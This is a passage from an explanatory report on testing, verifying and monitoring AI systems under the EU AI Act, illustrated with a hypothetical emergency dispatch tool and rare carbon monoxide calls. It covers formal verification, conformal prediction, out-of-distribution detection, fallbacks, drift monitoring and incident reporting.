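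The proof turns a known hard problem, 3-SAT, into a network. A 3-SAT problem is a list of clauses such as "A or B or not C", and the task is to find true and false values that satisfy all of them. If 1 stands for true and 0 for false, a single ReLU can represent a clause with parts q₁, q₂ and q₃:

y = 1 − max(0, 1 − (q₁ + q₂ + q₃))

The result for a clause is 1 if at least one of its parts is true and 0 otherwise. The network computes "not C" as 1 − C and adds up the results for all the clauses. With n clauses, the sum reaches n only if every clause is satisfied. A verifier that was always fast could therefore solve every 3-SAT problem quickly, which most computer scientists believe is impossible.

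This describes the worst case. On the aircraft networks, Katz and colleagues often found that splitting on about 10% of the ReLUs settled all the others.

### What current tools can handle

In *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) compare thirteen tools. The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines formula-based bounds with splitting. In this selection of its results, a problem counts as solved if the tool returned a proof or a counterexample in time:

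| Networks | Parameters in each | Problems solved by the winner |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence classifiers | 4,000 | 1,080 of 1,080 |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | 186 of 186 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 123 of 200 |
| A large image classifier (VGG16) | 138 million | 18 of 18 |

The tools had about two minutes for each aircraft problem, some of which had once taken days. The number of parameters does not reliably indicate how hard a network is to verify. Some of the problems for the largest network allowed only one pixel to change. The transformers, which use the same basic design as language models, were tiny but much harder to verify. Their problems allowed every colour value in an image to change by one step out of 255, and the networks classified only about 60% of ordinary test images correctly. A language model such as Qwen3-32B has over 200 times as many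 parameters as the largest network in the competition.

The two sentence classifiers, one of which recognises medical queries, are closest to the dispatch tool. To define a region, the benchmark's designers rewrote a sentence in many ways, had a language model turn each version into 30 numbers, and took the smallest box containing all the results. The winner proved that the classification stays the same throughout 418 boxes and found counterexamples in the other 662. However, a counterexample is a point in the box and may not correspond to any sentence a person could say. The proofs do not cover the language model that produces the 30 numbers.

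Verifiers can have bugs. The competition's organisers marked one of the winner's answers as incorrect, and 94 answers from NeuralSAT, which came fourth. They marked none as incorrect from the second-placed tool, Vibecheck, which its developers wrote with Claude Code over two months. Rounding is another problem, because many verifiers assume exact arithmetic, while computers round numbers when they run networks. Ladner and colleagues want verifiers to eventually output proofs that other software can check.

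A proof, like a test, has to be repeated after retraining. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) reports that provable robustness also varies greatly with the random seed.

### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing needs no access to a network's weights. It builds a new classifier that adds random noise to many copies of an input, runs the original network on each copy and returns the most common answer. In *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) proved that this answer stays the same for every input within a distance

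R = (σ/2) × [Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB)]

Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise, pA is the probability of the most common answer and pB is the probability of the second most common. Φ⁻¹ is the bell-curve conversion written as z earlier, in the measure of call-takers' skill. If σ is 0.5, pA is 0.9 and pB is 0.1, the certified radius is 0.25 × (1.28 + 1.28), or about 0.64.

The proof works because a small change to the input shifts the cloud of noisy copies only slightly. The old and new clouds overlap, which limits how far the share of copies that get the original answer can fall. In the worst case, that share falls from 90% to about 75% at a distance of 0.3, and to 50% at 0.64. Beyond 0.64, the other answer could become the more common one.

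Distance here means the square root of the sum of the squared changes. For an image whose colour values run from 0 to 1, a radius of 0.64 allows one value to change by 163 steps out of 255, or a hundred values by 16 steps each. If all 150,528 values in a standard image change equally, each can change by less than half a step. Brightening the whole picture by one step, which nobody would notice, therefore falls outside the guarantee.

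The guarantee applies to the smoothed classifier and does not mean that its answer is right. It holds only with high probability, because the software has to estimate pA from a sample. Cohen and colleagues used 100,000 noisy copies per image, which took 110 seconds on the hardware of the time and left at most a 0.1% chance of a false certificate. Noise also reduces accuracy. With σ at 0.5, their classifier was right on 57% of images from ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs. It was both right and certified to a radius of 1 on 37%.

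A provider of the dispatch tool could add noise to the recording and certify that faint hiss will not change the mark. But a caller who says "my head's killing me" instead of "I have a headache" changes the recording far more than any such certificate would cover.

### Properties that nobody can write down

Most edge cases are not small changes to a known input. A provider could certify a region around each of the year's 20 carbon monoxide recordings, but the next carbon monoxide call would almost certainly fall outside all of those regions. If the tool wrongly marks one of the 20 as not urgent, the proof might establish only that it makes the same mistake on every nearby recording.

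To cover the next caller, the provider would need a mathematical definition of "a caller with carbon monoxide poisoning" in terms of sounds or words, and nobody can write one. Some of these callers may say exactly what a person with flu would say, so no definition based on the words alone could distinguish the two conditions.

The difficulty goes beyond this example. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) describes the traditional view that developers use machine learning when they have examples but no general algorithm. If the provider could define the right answer for every call, it could program that definition directly. According to *The CAISAR Platform* (2025), research has concentrated on robustness to small changes in the input partly because that property is well defined even when a full specification is impractical or impossible.

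A second neural network can also define the region. One set of problems in the competition uses a network that generates slanted versions of handwritten digits, and the winner solved all 72. A provider could train a generator of carbon monoxide calls and try to prove that the tool marks everything it produces as urgent. However, *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) acknowledges that the guarantee is only as good as the network in the specification. For example, the proof would not cover confused callers if the generator never produced any.

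### Narrow properties and simple components

Some useful properties can be proved without defining the rare case. Suppose one component of the dispatch tool turns each call into 30 yes-or-no answers, and a small network scores them. The provider could try to prove that the network scores every call with a headache and a second ill person above 0.4, whatever the other 28 answers are. That proof would cover about 268 million combinations of answers, which could include a carbon monoxide call unlike any in the archive.

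The provider still needs statistical tests of whatever supplies the inputs, including the alarm, as it would with a hand-written rule. But it no longer has to test the scoring network on one combination of inputs at a time.

Aviation is a good test of this limited role because many of its inputs are physical measurements. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) studied the question with the manufacturer Collins Aerospace. EASA's *IPC Project ForMuLA* concludes that formal methods can help assess a model's stability, robustness and intended behaviour for some of the agency's certification objectives. It doesn't recommend particular methods or tools.

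Collins has also contributed problems to the verification competition, using networks that estimate the remaining life of a mechanical component from sensor readings. Some properties require the estimate to stay within an expected range when the readings are within given ranges. Others concern how the estimate responds when readings shift by 5% to 20%. Engineers can write such properties down because they know what the sensors measure and how parts wear out. Seven tools solved all 62 problems, proving the property in 45 and finding a counterexample in 17.

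EASA published its first regulatory proposal on AI in November 2025. The proposal sets out specifications for trustworthy AI in response to the part of the AI Act that contains Articles 13 to 15. It covers AI that assists people or works with them (Aviación al Día, *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation*, 2025). The agency planned a second proposal for 2026 to apply this general framework to particular areas of aviation. In September, *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) described the agency as moving towards such requirements.

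EASA's work supports using proofs as evidence for particular objectives, but not as a substitute for other evidence. Unless the rules for each area specify the properties to prove, each manufacturer will have to choose its own, and could make the same kind of mistake as the experts who chose a property that 35 of the ACAS Xu networks violated harmlessly.

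## Recognising unfamiliar cases in use and falling back safely

However thoroughly a provider tests the dispatch tool, some callers will say things the tests did not cover. The tool could still handle these calls safely if it detected them and passed them on. Engineers call this abstention, or deferral when a person or another system takes over the case. It requires a signal that the call is beyond what the tool can reliably handle, and a fallback that is ready in time.

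### Confidence and calibration

The simplest signal is the tool's own score. A model is calibrated if its scores match how often calls turn out to be urgent, so that about 30% of the calls it scores at 0.3 are urgent. Developers check this by grouping calls with similar scores and comparing each group's average score with its share of urgent calls. If the two differ, developers can often correct the scores without retraining the model.

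With calibrated scores, a provider can calculate which calls to refer to a nurse. Suppose a missed emergency is 57 times as bad as an unnecessary ambulance, as in the oversight example, and having a nurse review a call is half as bad as an unnecessary ambulance. If the nurse is always right, a review is better than marking the call as not urgent when 57 × score is more than 0.5, which means a score above about 0.9%. A review is better than sending an ambulance at once when the score is below 50%. The tool should therefore refer calls with scores between about 0.9% and 50%.

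But calibration only measures whether scores are right on average. Suppose the tool scores 20,000 calls at 0.5% and 100 of them are urgent, so it is perfectly calibrated at that score. If ten of those 100 urgent callers have carbon monoxide poisoning, the tool still refers none of them. Correcting the scores can't help, because all calls with the same score get the same correction.

Confidence is also a poor guide to whether an input is unfamiliar. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that a classifier's uncertainty is about which of its known labels fits best. A model trained on cats and dogs may confidently call an aeroplane a dog, yet be unsure about a blurred photograph of a cat. A confidence threshold would flag the cat and accept the aeroplane.

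### Detectors of unfamiliar inputs

Researchers call an input "out of distribution" if it comes from a different source or class than the training data. Many detectors identify such inputs by examining a network's features, the numbers it computes just before its answer. A common method calculates the centre and spread of the features for each known class, then flags any input whose features lie far from every centre.

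This kind of detection works only if the network has learned features that set the unfamiliar inputs apart. Li and colleagues trained a network on aeroplanes, cats and trucks and then showed it dogs. They measured the detector by its AUROC, the chance that it ranks a random unfamiliar input as stranger than a random familiar one. It scored 0.537, where guessing scores 0.5, because the network's training had never required it to tell dogs from cats. Li and colleagues found that larger models and more data did not remove the underlying problem.

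The share of unfamiliar cases that a detector misses depends greatly on the test. *Fi-ImageNet-1k* (Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues, 2026) collects 655 images that an earlier project had assigned to one of 1,000 standard classes, although they belonged to none of them. When each detector was set to flag 5% of familiar images, the best combination of model and detector still missed 51% of the unfamiliar ones. On 11 older test sets, the best detectors for one strong classifier missed between 1% and 48%. The new images are deliberately hard, since people had already mistaken them for something familiar, but real cases can be hard in the same way, such as a poisoning whose symptoms sound like flu.

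Rozumnyi and colleagues had a more encouraging result with detectors that compare an image with both the names of known classes and a list of things it might be instead. When they put the correct names of the unfamiliar objects on that list, the best model missed only 6% of those objects. For the dispatch tool, this suggests asking clinicians in advance which dangerous conditions resemble flu, and checking for those by name.

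Results on text are mixed. The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) cites evidence that language models can detect unfamiliar inputs effectively even without extra training. But Saghir (2026), in *Useful Features, Backward Scores*, found that one detector's AUROC for spam fell from 0.919 to 0.530 when the spam and the ordinary messages had similar lengths, so it had mostly been detecting length. Another score tended to rank hateful tweets as more normal than ordinary ones, with an AUROC of 0.444. The tests used small language models, and the same score did well on some other tasks. A provider therefore has to test a detector on the provider's own calls and check that it isn't just flagging long ones.

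*CCD* (2026) compared 17 detectors on tables of data, and the best had an average AUROC of 0.818. It fell to 0.689 when the second-smallest class in each table served as the unfamiliar group.

### What a detector can't learn

Fang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, asked whether better algorithms could solve this. They call detection learnable if a single algorithm, given enough familiar examples, can come as close as we like to the lowest achievable error for any combination of familiar and unfamiliar data within a stated range.

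They proved that this is generally impossible when the two kinds of data overlap. Suppose 1% of familiar callers and half of unfamiliar ones give the same description of flu. The tool makes fewer errors by accepting that description if fewer than about 2% of all calls are unfamiliar, and by flagging it if more are. The training data contain only familiar calls, so they can't be used to work out which is the case.

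Fang and colleagues proved that learning to detect unfamiliar inputs is impossible for many standard families of models, even when familiar and unfamiliar inputs don't overlap. A gap in the training data may be an ordinary kind of call that hasn't come in yet or something new, and you can't tell which from the examples. The researchers conclude that nobody should expect one detector to work everywhere. *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2024) extends these limits to how well a detector ranks inputs from familiar to unfamiliar, so choosing a different threshold doesn't avoid them.

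*A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025) strengthened the negative result but also found conditions under which detection is learnable. One is that unfamiliar inputs always lie at least a fixed distance from familiar ones. A call in a language absent from the archive might meet that condition. A carbon monoxide call probably doesn't, because its words are ordinary and only the cause is rare.

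### Conformal prediction

Instead of deciding whether an input is strange, a system can return several possible answers. Conformal prediction makes this set of answers large enough to contain the true one at a chosen rate. Suppose the provider adds a model that gives each possible cause of a call a probability, and wants the set to contain the true cause 90% of the time:

1. It takes 999 past calls with confirmed causes that it did not use for training. For each, it computes 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the true cause.
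2. It sorts these numbers and takes the 900th smallest as the threshold. With n calls and a permitted error rate α, the position is (n + 1) × (1 − α), rounded up. Here the threshold is, say, 0.85.
3. For a new call, it lists every cause for which 1 minus the probability is at most 0.85, so every cause with a probability of at least 15%.

If the model gives a caller 60% for flu, 20% for migraine and 2% for carbon monoxide poisoning, the set contains flu and migraine. The tool could refer any call whose set contains a dangerous cause.

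The guarantee follows from an argument about ranks. If the new call comes from the same source as the other 999, its number is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the order, so it has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 900. This holds even for a bad model, although a bad model produces larger sets. The argument no longer holds if the mix of calls changes over time.

Like calibration, the guarantee is an average. Coverage, the share of sets that contain the true answer, can be 90% overall and 0% for a group that makes up 1% of cases, if it is 90.9% for the other cases (0.99 × 90.9% = 90%). Carbon monoxide calls are 0.01% of the centre's calls, so the tool could leave the true cause out of all twenty sets and still have 90% coverage overall if its coverage for the other calls were 90.009%.

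In *Conformal Prediction for Long-Tailed Classification*, Ding, Fermanian and Salmon (2025) applied standard conformal prediction to photographs of 1,081 plant species, most of them rare in the data. At 90% overall coverage, the prediction sets contained only 1.57 species on average, but for 421 species they included the right answer less than half the time.

### Why no method can promise 90% to every caller

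A caller would prefer a guarantee for calls exactly like their own. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) restates a theorem by Vovk and by Lei and Wasserman that rules this out for numerical predictions, such as a patient's change in blood pressure. If a method guarantees coverage at every individual input, whatever the data are like, its prediction ranges must have infinite average length at almost every input that has no chance of recurring exactly. Without a second example of the same input, the method can't exclude a completely different answer there. Assuming that similar inputs have similar answers can get around the theorem, but the guarantee then depends on that assumption being true.

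A natural compromise is to guarantee 90% coverage for every group above a certain size. Barber and colleagues proved that this is hardly better than simply requiring much higher coverage overall. If a group makes up a share δ of cases, an overall error rate of α × δ keeps the group's error rate at or below α, even if all the errors fall on that group. For a group as rare as the carbon monoxide callers, that means 99.999% overall coverage. The provider would need at least 99,999 past calls with confirmed causes to set the threshold, and with fewer the method has to list every possible cause. Even with enough calls, the sets would probably be too large to use.

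### Guarantees for named groups

A provider can do better by naming the groups in advance. The simplest method sets a separate threshold for each true answer. With the year's 20 carbon monoxide calls and a 90% target, the threshold is the 19th smallest of the 20 numbers for those calls. If that threshold is 0.996, the set includes carbon monoxide whenever the model gives it a probability of at least 0.4%.

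This guarantee holds only on average over all the samples of 20 calls that the provider might have drawn. With a single sample, there is a 39% chance that true coverage is below 90% and a 7% chance that it is below 80%. A 99% target would need at least 99 such calls, or five years' worth.

The other drawback is that the sets can be too large. When Ding and colleagues set a threshold for each plant species, no species had coverage below 50%, but the average set contained 780 species. As a compromise, they divided each predicted probability by how common the species was. In the dispatch example, a 2% chance of carbon monoxide is 200 times its usual rate, while a 60% chance of flu might be only six times its usual rate, so carbon monoxide would move to the top of the list. For the plants, this method reduced the average set to 2.57 species but left 180 species poorly covered. It also guarantees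 only the overall coverage rate.

Groups can also be defined by the input, such as callers over 80 or callers who report a headache. *Conformal Prediction with Conditional Guarantees* (Gibbs, Cherian and Candès, 2023) gives a method with exact coverage for any finite list of such groups, even if they overlap. *Kandinsky Conformal Prediction* (2025) extends guarantees to overlapping groups defined by the input and the true answer together, such as poisoned callers over 80. The choice of method matters for small groups. In a test on predicting the course of Alzheimer's disease, *When Is a Conformal Guarantee Fair?* (2026) found that separate thresholds gave too little coverage to 71% of high-risk subgroups. The method of Gibbs and colleagues restored coverage but widened the prediction ranges.

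None of these methods covers a group that nobody has named.

### The base-rate problem

Suppose a detector catches 95% of the carbon monoxide calls and wrongly flags 5% of all others. Each year it would raise 19 true alarms and about 10,000 false ones (0.05 × 199,980), or 27 false alarms a day. Only one alarm in 527 would be true. For half the alarms to be true, the detector would have to wrongly flag no more than about one call in 10,500. These figures are also generous. A detector that missed 51% of the rare calls, as the best one did on the hard images, would raise about ten true alarms for the same 10,000 false ones.

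Real dispatch centres have this problem even with much more common emergencies. *Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest* (Blomberg, Christensen and colleagues, 2021) describes a model that analysed emergency calls in Copenhagen for signs of cardiac arrest. Of the 169,049 calls it processed, 0.7% were cardiac arrests. It detected 85% of these and wrongly flagged 2.6% of the other calls, but only 17.8% of its alerts were correct. Carbon monoxide calls in the dispatch example are about 65 times rarer than cardiac arrests were in Copenhagen.

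The centre can cope with many false alarms if each takes little time to handle. The screen could prompt the call-taker to ask whether anyone else at home is ill, since the centre cannot send 10,000 extra ambulances. At 15 seconds a call, the question takes about 42 hours a year. If 90% of the flagged poisoned callers say yes and 2% of the other flagged callers do, the centre sends ambulances to 17 poisoned callers and 200 others, so one in 13 is a true case. During a flu epidemic, far more than 2% would say yes, and the centre would need another question, such as whether the symptoms improve outdoors.

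### Fallbacks and the time they need

Once a guard has flagged a call, something else has to handle it. The options differ mainly in how soon they are ready:

| Fallback | When it is ready | What can defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| A simple rule, such as treating a headache as urgent if a second person is ill | At once | The caller never mentions the second person |
| A second, independent system | At once if it always runs alongside the first; perhaps minutes later if someone has to start it | It makes the same mistakes |
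| A safe stop, in which the tool shows no mark | At once | Staff have forgotten how to work without it |
| A person | At once if already on the line; minutes later if a specialist has to join | Too many calls arrive together |

A second system helps much less if its errors aren't independent of the first's. If two systems each miss 10% of carbon monoxide calls and their errors are unrelated, both will miss the same call about once in five years. But if both learned from the same archive that flu is harmless, the second might miss 80% of the calls that the first misses. Both would then miss the same call about eight times in five years.

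A system can fall back by stopping only if stopping is safe. The dispatch centre can switch off the tool because call-takers can answer without it, but the centre must keep answering calls. An aircraft in flight can't simply stop, so it needs a fallback that keeps working.

Handing calls to a person can fail when there are too many of them, even if the person judges each one well. The centre gets about 23 calls an hour. If the tool refers 5% of them to a nurse who needs five minutes for each, the nurse gets about one call an hour. During a chemical leak, calls might triple and the tool might find 40% of them unfamiliar. The nurse would then get 27 calls an hour but could handle only 12. A provider should therefore work out the capacity needed for a day when many calls are unfamiliar for the same reason.

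Even a correct alarm may also save little time. In Copenhagen, the model's alert came about 1.4 minutes into the call on average, and dispatchers without it recognised the cardiac arrest at about 1.7 minutes. Even if they had acted on every alert at once, they would have gained only about 20 seconds.

The guard must also show when it has failed. The Copenhagen model was out of action for about a quarter of the calls during the trial, and dispatchers who saw no alert did not know whether it was running. Blomberg and colleagues deliberately withheld this information for the experiment, but withholding it in ordinary use would be dangerous. A dispatch tool that produces no score within two seconds should display "no score", so that nobody mistakes a missing alert for "not urgent".

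### When the fallback itself fails

A fallback that is hardly ever used can break without anyone noticing. *BT fined £17.5m for 999 call-handling failures* (2024), an announcement by the British communications regulator Ofcom, describes an example at BT, the company that connects emergency calls in the United Kingdom. At 06:24 on 25 June 2023, an error in a configuration file began to disrupt BT's call-handling system. BT tried to switch to its disaster recovery platform, but the attempt failed because the instructions were poor and the team did not know the process. The partial disruption became a total outage.

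BT had moved calls to the backup platform by 08:50, but it had too little capacity to meet demand reliably, and problems continued until normal service returned at 16:56. Nearly 14,000 call attempts failed. Ofcom had no confirmed reports of serious harm, but found that BT had been ill-prepared. The system did not use AI, but a backup for the dispatch tool could fail in the same ways.

The obvious remedy is to rehearse switching to the backup. As with rare calls, the centre needs 59 successes in a row to be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 5%. If it switched only in real emergencies, once a year, this would take 59 years. With weekly rehearsals, it would take just over a year. Some rehearsals should take place at busy hours and on night shifts, because one held on a quiet morning would not have revealed that BT's backup was too small. The centre could also route a few ordinary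 calls through the backup every day, so that staff know how to use it and notice when it stops working.

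## Keeping performance steady after release

A dispatch tool that meets every claim on the day of release may miss more urgent calls a year later, even if nobody has changed its code. Developers fit a model to past data, so its performance depends on how closely new calls resemble the old ones. In *Temporal Quality Degradation in AI Models* (2022), Vela and colleagues trained four common kinds of model on 32 datasets from medicine, transport, finance and weather, then tested them on progressively later data. Performance declined with time in 91% of cases. Some models got slowly worse, while others worked well for a long time and then failed abruptly. These were experiments on stored data, so 91% isn't a failure rate for products that a provider maintains, but a provider can't assume that performance will stay steady if it does nothing.

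### Changes in the world

Sometimes the inputs change, which researchers call data drift or covariate shift. If the centre moves to internet telephony, for example, the speech recogniser may make more errors because the sound is compressed. Nolte and colleagues mention a hospital's new X-ray machine, which can change the format or look of the images.

The sepsis warning model that missed two thirds of cases in an outside evaluation also had this problem. In that 2021 evaluation, at the University of Michigan's hospital, Wong and colleagues measured an AUROC of 0.63, compared with the 0.76 to 0.83 the developer had reported. Differences between hospitals or in how each group defined sepsis may explain much of that gap. A second study by Wong and colleagues is clearer evidence of change over time. In 24 American hospitals, the model's daily alerts rose by 43% in the first weeks of the Covid-19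 pandemic, even though the hospitals had 35% fewer patients.

The relation between inputs and outcomes can also change, which researchers call concept drift. Suppose 5,000 callers a year report a headache and tiredness. Twenty of them (0.4%) have carbon monoxide poisoning, and none of the others needs an ambulance. One winter many households buy cheap gas heaters, and the number of poisonings triples to 60, or about 1.2% of these calls. The callers use the same words as before, so the tool gives them the same scores. Under the earlier assumptions, a call is worth referring to a nurse once the chance of an emergency exceeds about 0.9%. All these calls should therefore now be referred, but a test of the inputs alone would detect almost no change.

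### Changes that the system causes

In a feedback loop, the system's own outputs distort its later data, as when a missed carbon monoxide call enters the archive as flu. Correct predictions can also distort the data. Suppose the tool flags a caller with chest pain and the ambulance arrives in time to prevent a cardiac arrest. If developers train the next version to predict cardiac arrests, this call becomes an example of chest pain without cardiac arrest. *Implications of the Use of Artificial Intelligence Predictive Models in Health Care Settings* (Vaid et al., 2023) simulated this effect with the records of about 130,000 intensive care admissions. After a model's use had prevented some of the outcomes it predicted, retraining it just once lowered its specificity by 9% to 39% at a fixed sensitivity of 90%.

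Article 15 mentions feedback loops only for systems that keep learning after release. Nolte and colleagues argue that providers of fixed models may still have to address them, because the loops can reduce accuracy, which Article 15 also protects. For example, callers might learn that the words "chest pain" bring an ambulance sooner and use them more freely. The words would then be weaker evidence of an emergency, even though the model had not changed.

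The dispatch centre can weaken these loops by hiding the tool's mark from the clinicians who review calls, and by asking them not to rely on the later outcome alone. It should also record which calls the tool influenced.

### Changes in the software

Some changes in performance come from a supplier's update to the model. In *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (2023), Chen, Zaharia and Zou gave the same questions to the March and June 2023 versions of two language models. GPT-4's accuracy at telling prime numbers from other numbers fell from 84% to 51%, while GPT-3.5 improved at the same task. These models are now old, but a provider that rents a model today can still find that a new version responds differently to the same prompt.

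An update to one AI system can also harm another that hasn't changed. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a paper from the Brussels think tank CERRE, gives a hypothetical example. A hospital uses one AI system to estimate patients' risk before surgery and another to monitor them afterwards. The second system uses the first one's risk scores to set its alarm thresholds. The first system's provider then recalibrates it on newer patients, which makes it more accurate for elderly people but changes what a given score means. As a result, the second system may raise too few alarms.

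A provider that builds on someone else's model should ask for a fixed version, advance notice of its retirement and enough time to test the replacement.

### What to log and which tests to run

For each call, the centre should record the audio where the law allows, the transcript, the score, the mark, the call-taker's decision and any technical failure. It should also record the version number of every component, including a supplier's model. Article 26 (European Commission edition) requires deployers to keep the logs under their control for at least six months. The centre receives an average of only ten carbon monoxide calls in six months, so it needs to keep these records for longer if data protection law permits.

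The checklist by Buscemi and colleagues includes whether a provider can detect drift, but it doesn't specify a test. A useful first test is to play the same stored recordings through the live system every day. Because the inputs are fixed, any change in the scores beyond the output's usual randomness must come from a change in the system. If the replayed scores stay the same while live results get worse, the cause is probably a change in the calls, the outcomes or how staff use the tool.

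The second test compares the distribution of live scores with the distribution at release. Lenders often use the population stability index for this:

PSI = Σ (new share − old share) × ln(new share / old share)

The index adds one term for each band of scores. Suppose 70% of calls had low scores at release, 20% had middling scores and 10% had high scores, and the shares are now 60%, 25% and 15%. The index is 0.015 + 0.011 + 0.020, or about 0.05. By a common rule of thumb, a value below 0.1 needs no action. Significance tests are less helpful here because they flag differences too small to matter when there are nearly 17,000 calls a month.

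The index is useless for monitoring carbon monoxide calls, because it would rise by only about 0.0000001 if all twenty moved from the high band to the low one. The centre could calculate it separately for callers who report headaches, but twenty calls among thousands would still have little effect.

A change in the data also doesn't prove that performance has changed. *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts for the Responsible Deployment of Clinical AI Models* (Subasri et al., 2025) studied predictions of death in hospital using records of 143,049 patients at seven Toronto hospitals. It detected shifts in patients' characteristics, routes of admission and laboratory tests. Models trained at community hospitals did worse at academic ones, but models trained at academic hospitals transferred well to community ones. After a drift alarm, the centre should check outcomes before deciding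 whether to retrain the tool.

### Outcomes that arrive late or never

Hospital diagnoses may take weeks to reach the dispatch centre. If an analyst counts June's missed calls in early July, many diagnoses will not have arrived and the count will be too low. To compare months fairly, the analyst should count each month's misses after the same delay, for example 60 days after the month ends.

The centre will not learn some outcomes unless it checks for them. A nurse could call back a random 1% of callers whom the tool marked as not urgent. These calls, about 1,700 a year, would find about two of the 200 missed emergencies. If the tool misses ten carbon monoxide calls, the sample has only a 10% chance of including even one.

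Targeted callbacks work better than random ones for a known danger. Calling all 5,000 people who reported a headache and tiredness would take about 417 hours a year at five minutes each. The nurse would have to call the same day, because carbon monoxide leaves the blood within hours. A prompt call might also save the person's life. Targeted callbacks would not reveal an emergency that starts with different symptoms, so the centre still needs some random checks.

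### How small a decline monitoring can detect

If the tool's sensitivity on the rare calls falls from 95% to 50%, it catches 10 of the 20 instead of 19, so it misses nine more urgent calls a year. Among 10,000 urgent calls, that lowers overall sensitivity by 0.09 percentage points, which is less than half the yearly standard error of 0.22 points if overall sensitivity is 95%. At 98%, the standard error is smaller, but the centre would still need about 38 years of calls before the decline and another 38 after it to have an 80% chance of detecting it with an ordinary significance test.

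Counting carbon monoxide calls separately solves much of this problem. With 20 such calls a year, a tool with 95% sensitivity would miss four or more in only 1.6% of years, while a tool with 50% sensitivity would miss that many almost every year. The centre could therefore investigate after the fourth miss in a year.

A running score can raise the alarm sooner. It starts at zero, and the analyst adds 4 for every carbon monoxide call that the tool misses and subtracts 1 for every one it catches, without going below zero. The alarm sounds at 8, so two misses in a row are enough. Statisticians call this a CUSUM chart, short for cumulative sum. These are the average waiting times from a score of zero:

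| True sensitivity | Confirmed calls before an alarm | Time at 20 calls a year |
|---|---|---|
| 95% (no decline) | 340 | 17 years |
| 80% | 22 | 13 months |
| 50% | 5 | 3 months |

These times hold only if the centre learns about every poisoning. If half the callers missed by a tool with 50% sensitivity are never diagnosed, the centre has only 15 confirmed poisoning calls a year, five of them misses. The alarm then takes about seven months on average to go off, plus the delay in receiving hospital records. The alarm also works only for kinds of emergency that someone has decided to count.

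### When to stop the system

The centre should decide before release which results will make it stop using the tool, and who can give the order. Otherwise, staff may keep waiting for one more month of data. Article 26 requires a deployer to suspend a system if the deployer has reason to think that using the system as instructed may present a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. The deployer must also tell the provider or distributor, and the authority, without undue delay.

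The University of Michigan's hospital stopped its sepsis alerts in April 2020, after the pandemic had changed its mix of patients and the model was raising false alarms. *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* (Finlayson et al., 2021) describes the decision.

If the running score reaches 8, the dispatch centre may not have to switch off the whole tool. It can hide the "not urgent" mark for callers who report headaches or tiredness and leave the other marks on screen. That suits a failure on one kind of call, provided that call-takers do better on those calls without the mark. Returning to the previous version helps only if an update caused the decline, not if the callers or their illnesses have changed.

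### New errors after an update

An update can improve average performance and still get some calls wrong that the old version got right. Suppose a new version catches 9,850 urgent calls where the old one caught 9,800. It may have caught 110 calls that the old version missed, and missed 60 that the old version caught. If ten of those 60 are carbon monoxide calls, the update makes those callers less safe.

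Staff also find it harder to catch errors on calls that the old version handled correctly. *Updates in Human-AI Teams* (Bansal et al., 2019) showed that a more accurate model can make people and AI perform worse together, because people have learned when to trust the old version. The dispatch centre's list of calls that the tool tends to miss may be wrong as soon as the tool is updated, so call-takers need a new list before they use the new version.

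Strictly, test results apply only to the version tested, so each new version would need its own 59 carbon monoxide calls, with none missed, to support a claim of 95% sensitivity. Twelve updates a year would need 708 new recordings, which would take about 35 years to collect. In practice the provider has to reuse recordings, but it can update less often and keep some unused recordings for major releases. Before any release, clinicians should also review the stored calls that only the old version got right.

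### Monitoring duties and incident reports

The European Commission's *Article 72* requires providers to collect and analyse data on a high-risk system's performance throughout its lifetime. The data must let the provider evaluate whether the system still meets the requirements, including those in Articles 13 to 15. Where relevant, the provider must also analyse how the system interacts with other AI systems, which would cover the hospital example. The monitoring plan is part of the technical documentation.

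Article 72 doesn't specify how large a decline the monitoring must be able to detect. The plan should therefore state the smallest decline the monitoring can detect for each important group, and how long detection would take.

The 2026 amendment by the European Parliament and Council removed the Commission's power to impose a binding template for the plan. The Commission must instead publish guidance with a voluntary template by 2 September 2027, three months before the requirements apply to the uses in Annex III.

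Providers must also report serious incidents, which include deaths and serious harm to health that the AI system caused "directly or indirectly", according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73*. A death could therefore count if a call-taker had followed the tool's wrong mark. The provider must report as soon as it has established a causal link or a reasonable likelihood of one, according to the European Commission's *Article 73*. The general limit is 15 days after the provider or deployer becomes aware of the incident, with a shorter limit for deaths. The amendment keeps these rules but requires some reports to go to the Commission's AI Office instead of a national authority. This would apply to a company that sells a dispatch tool based on a language model it developed.

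Articles 72 and 73 have formally applied since 2 August 2026, but, like the right to explanation, they depend on a definition of high-risk systems that the amendment postponed.

Incident reports can reveal serious faults, but they are a poor way to measure performance. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee and colleagues, 2025) examined 950 AI-enabled medical devices authorised in the United States. Sixty of the devices had 182 recalls in total, and about 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorisation, which supports close monitoring in the first months. But a recall happens only after someone notices a problem. If a doctor records a poisoned caller's death as pneumonia, for example, nobody will report the tool. *A General Framework for Governing Marketed AI/ML Medical Devices* (Babic and colleagues, 2025) studied American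 reports of harm from AI-enabled medical devices and found the reporting system insufficient for assessing their safety and effectiveness.

### Which changes require a new assessment

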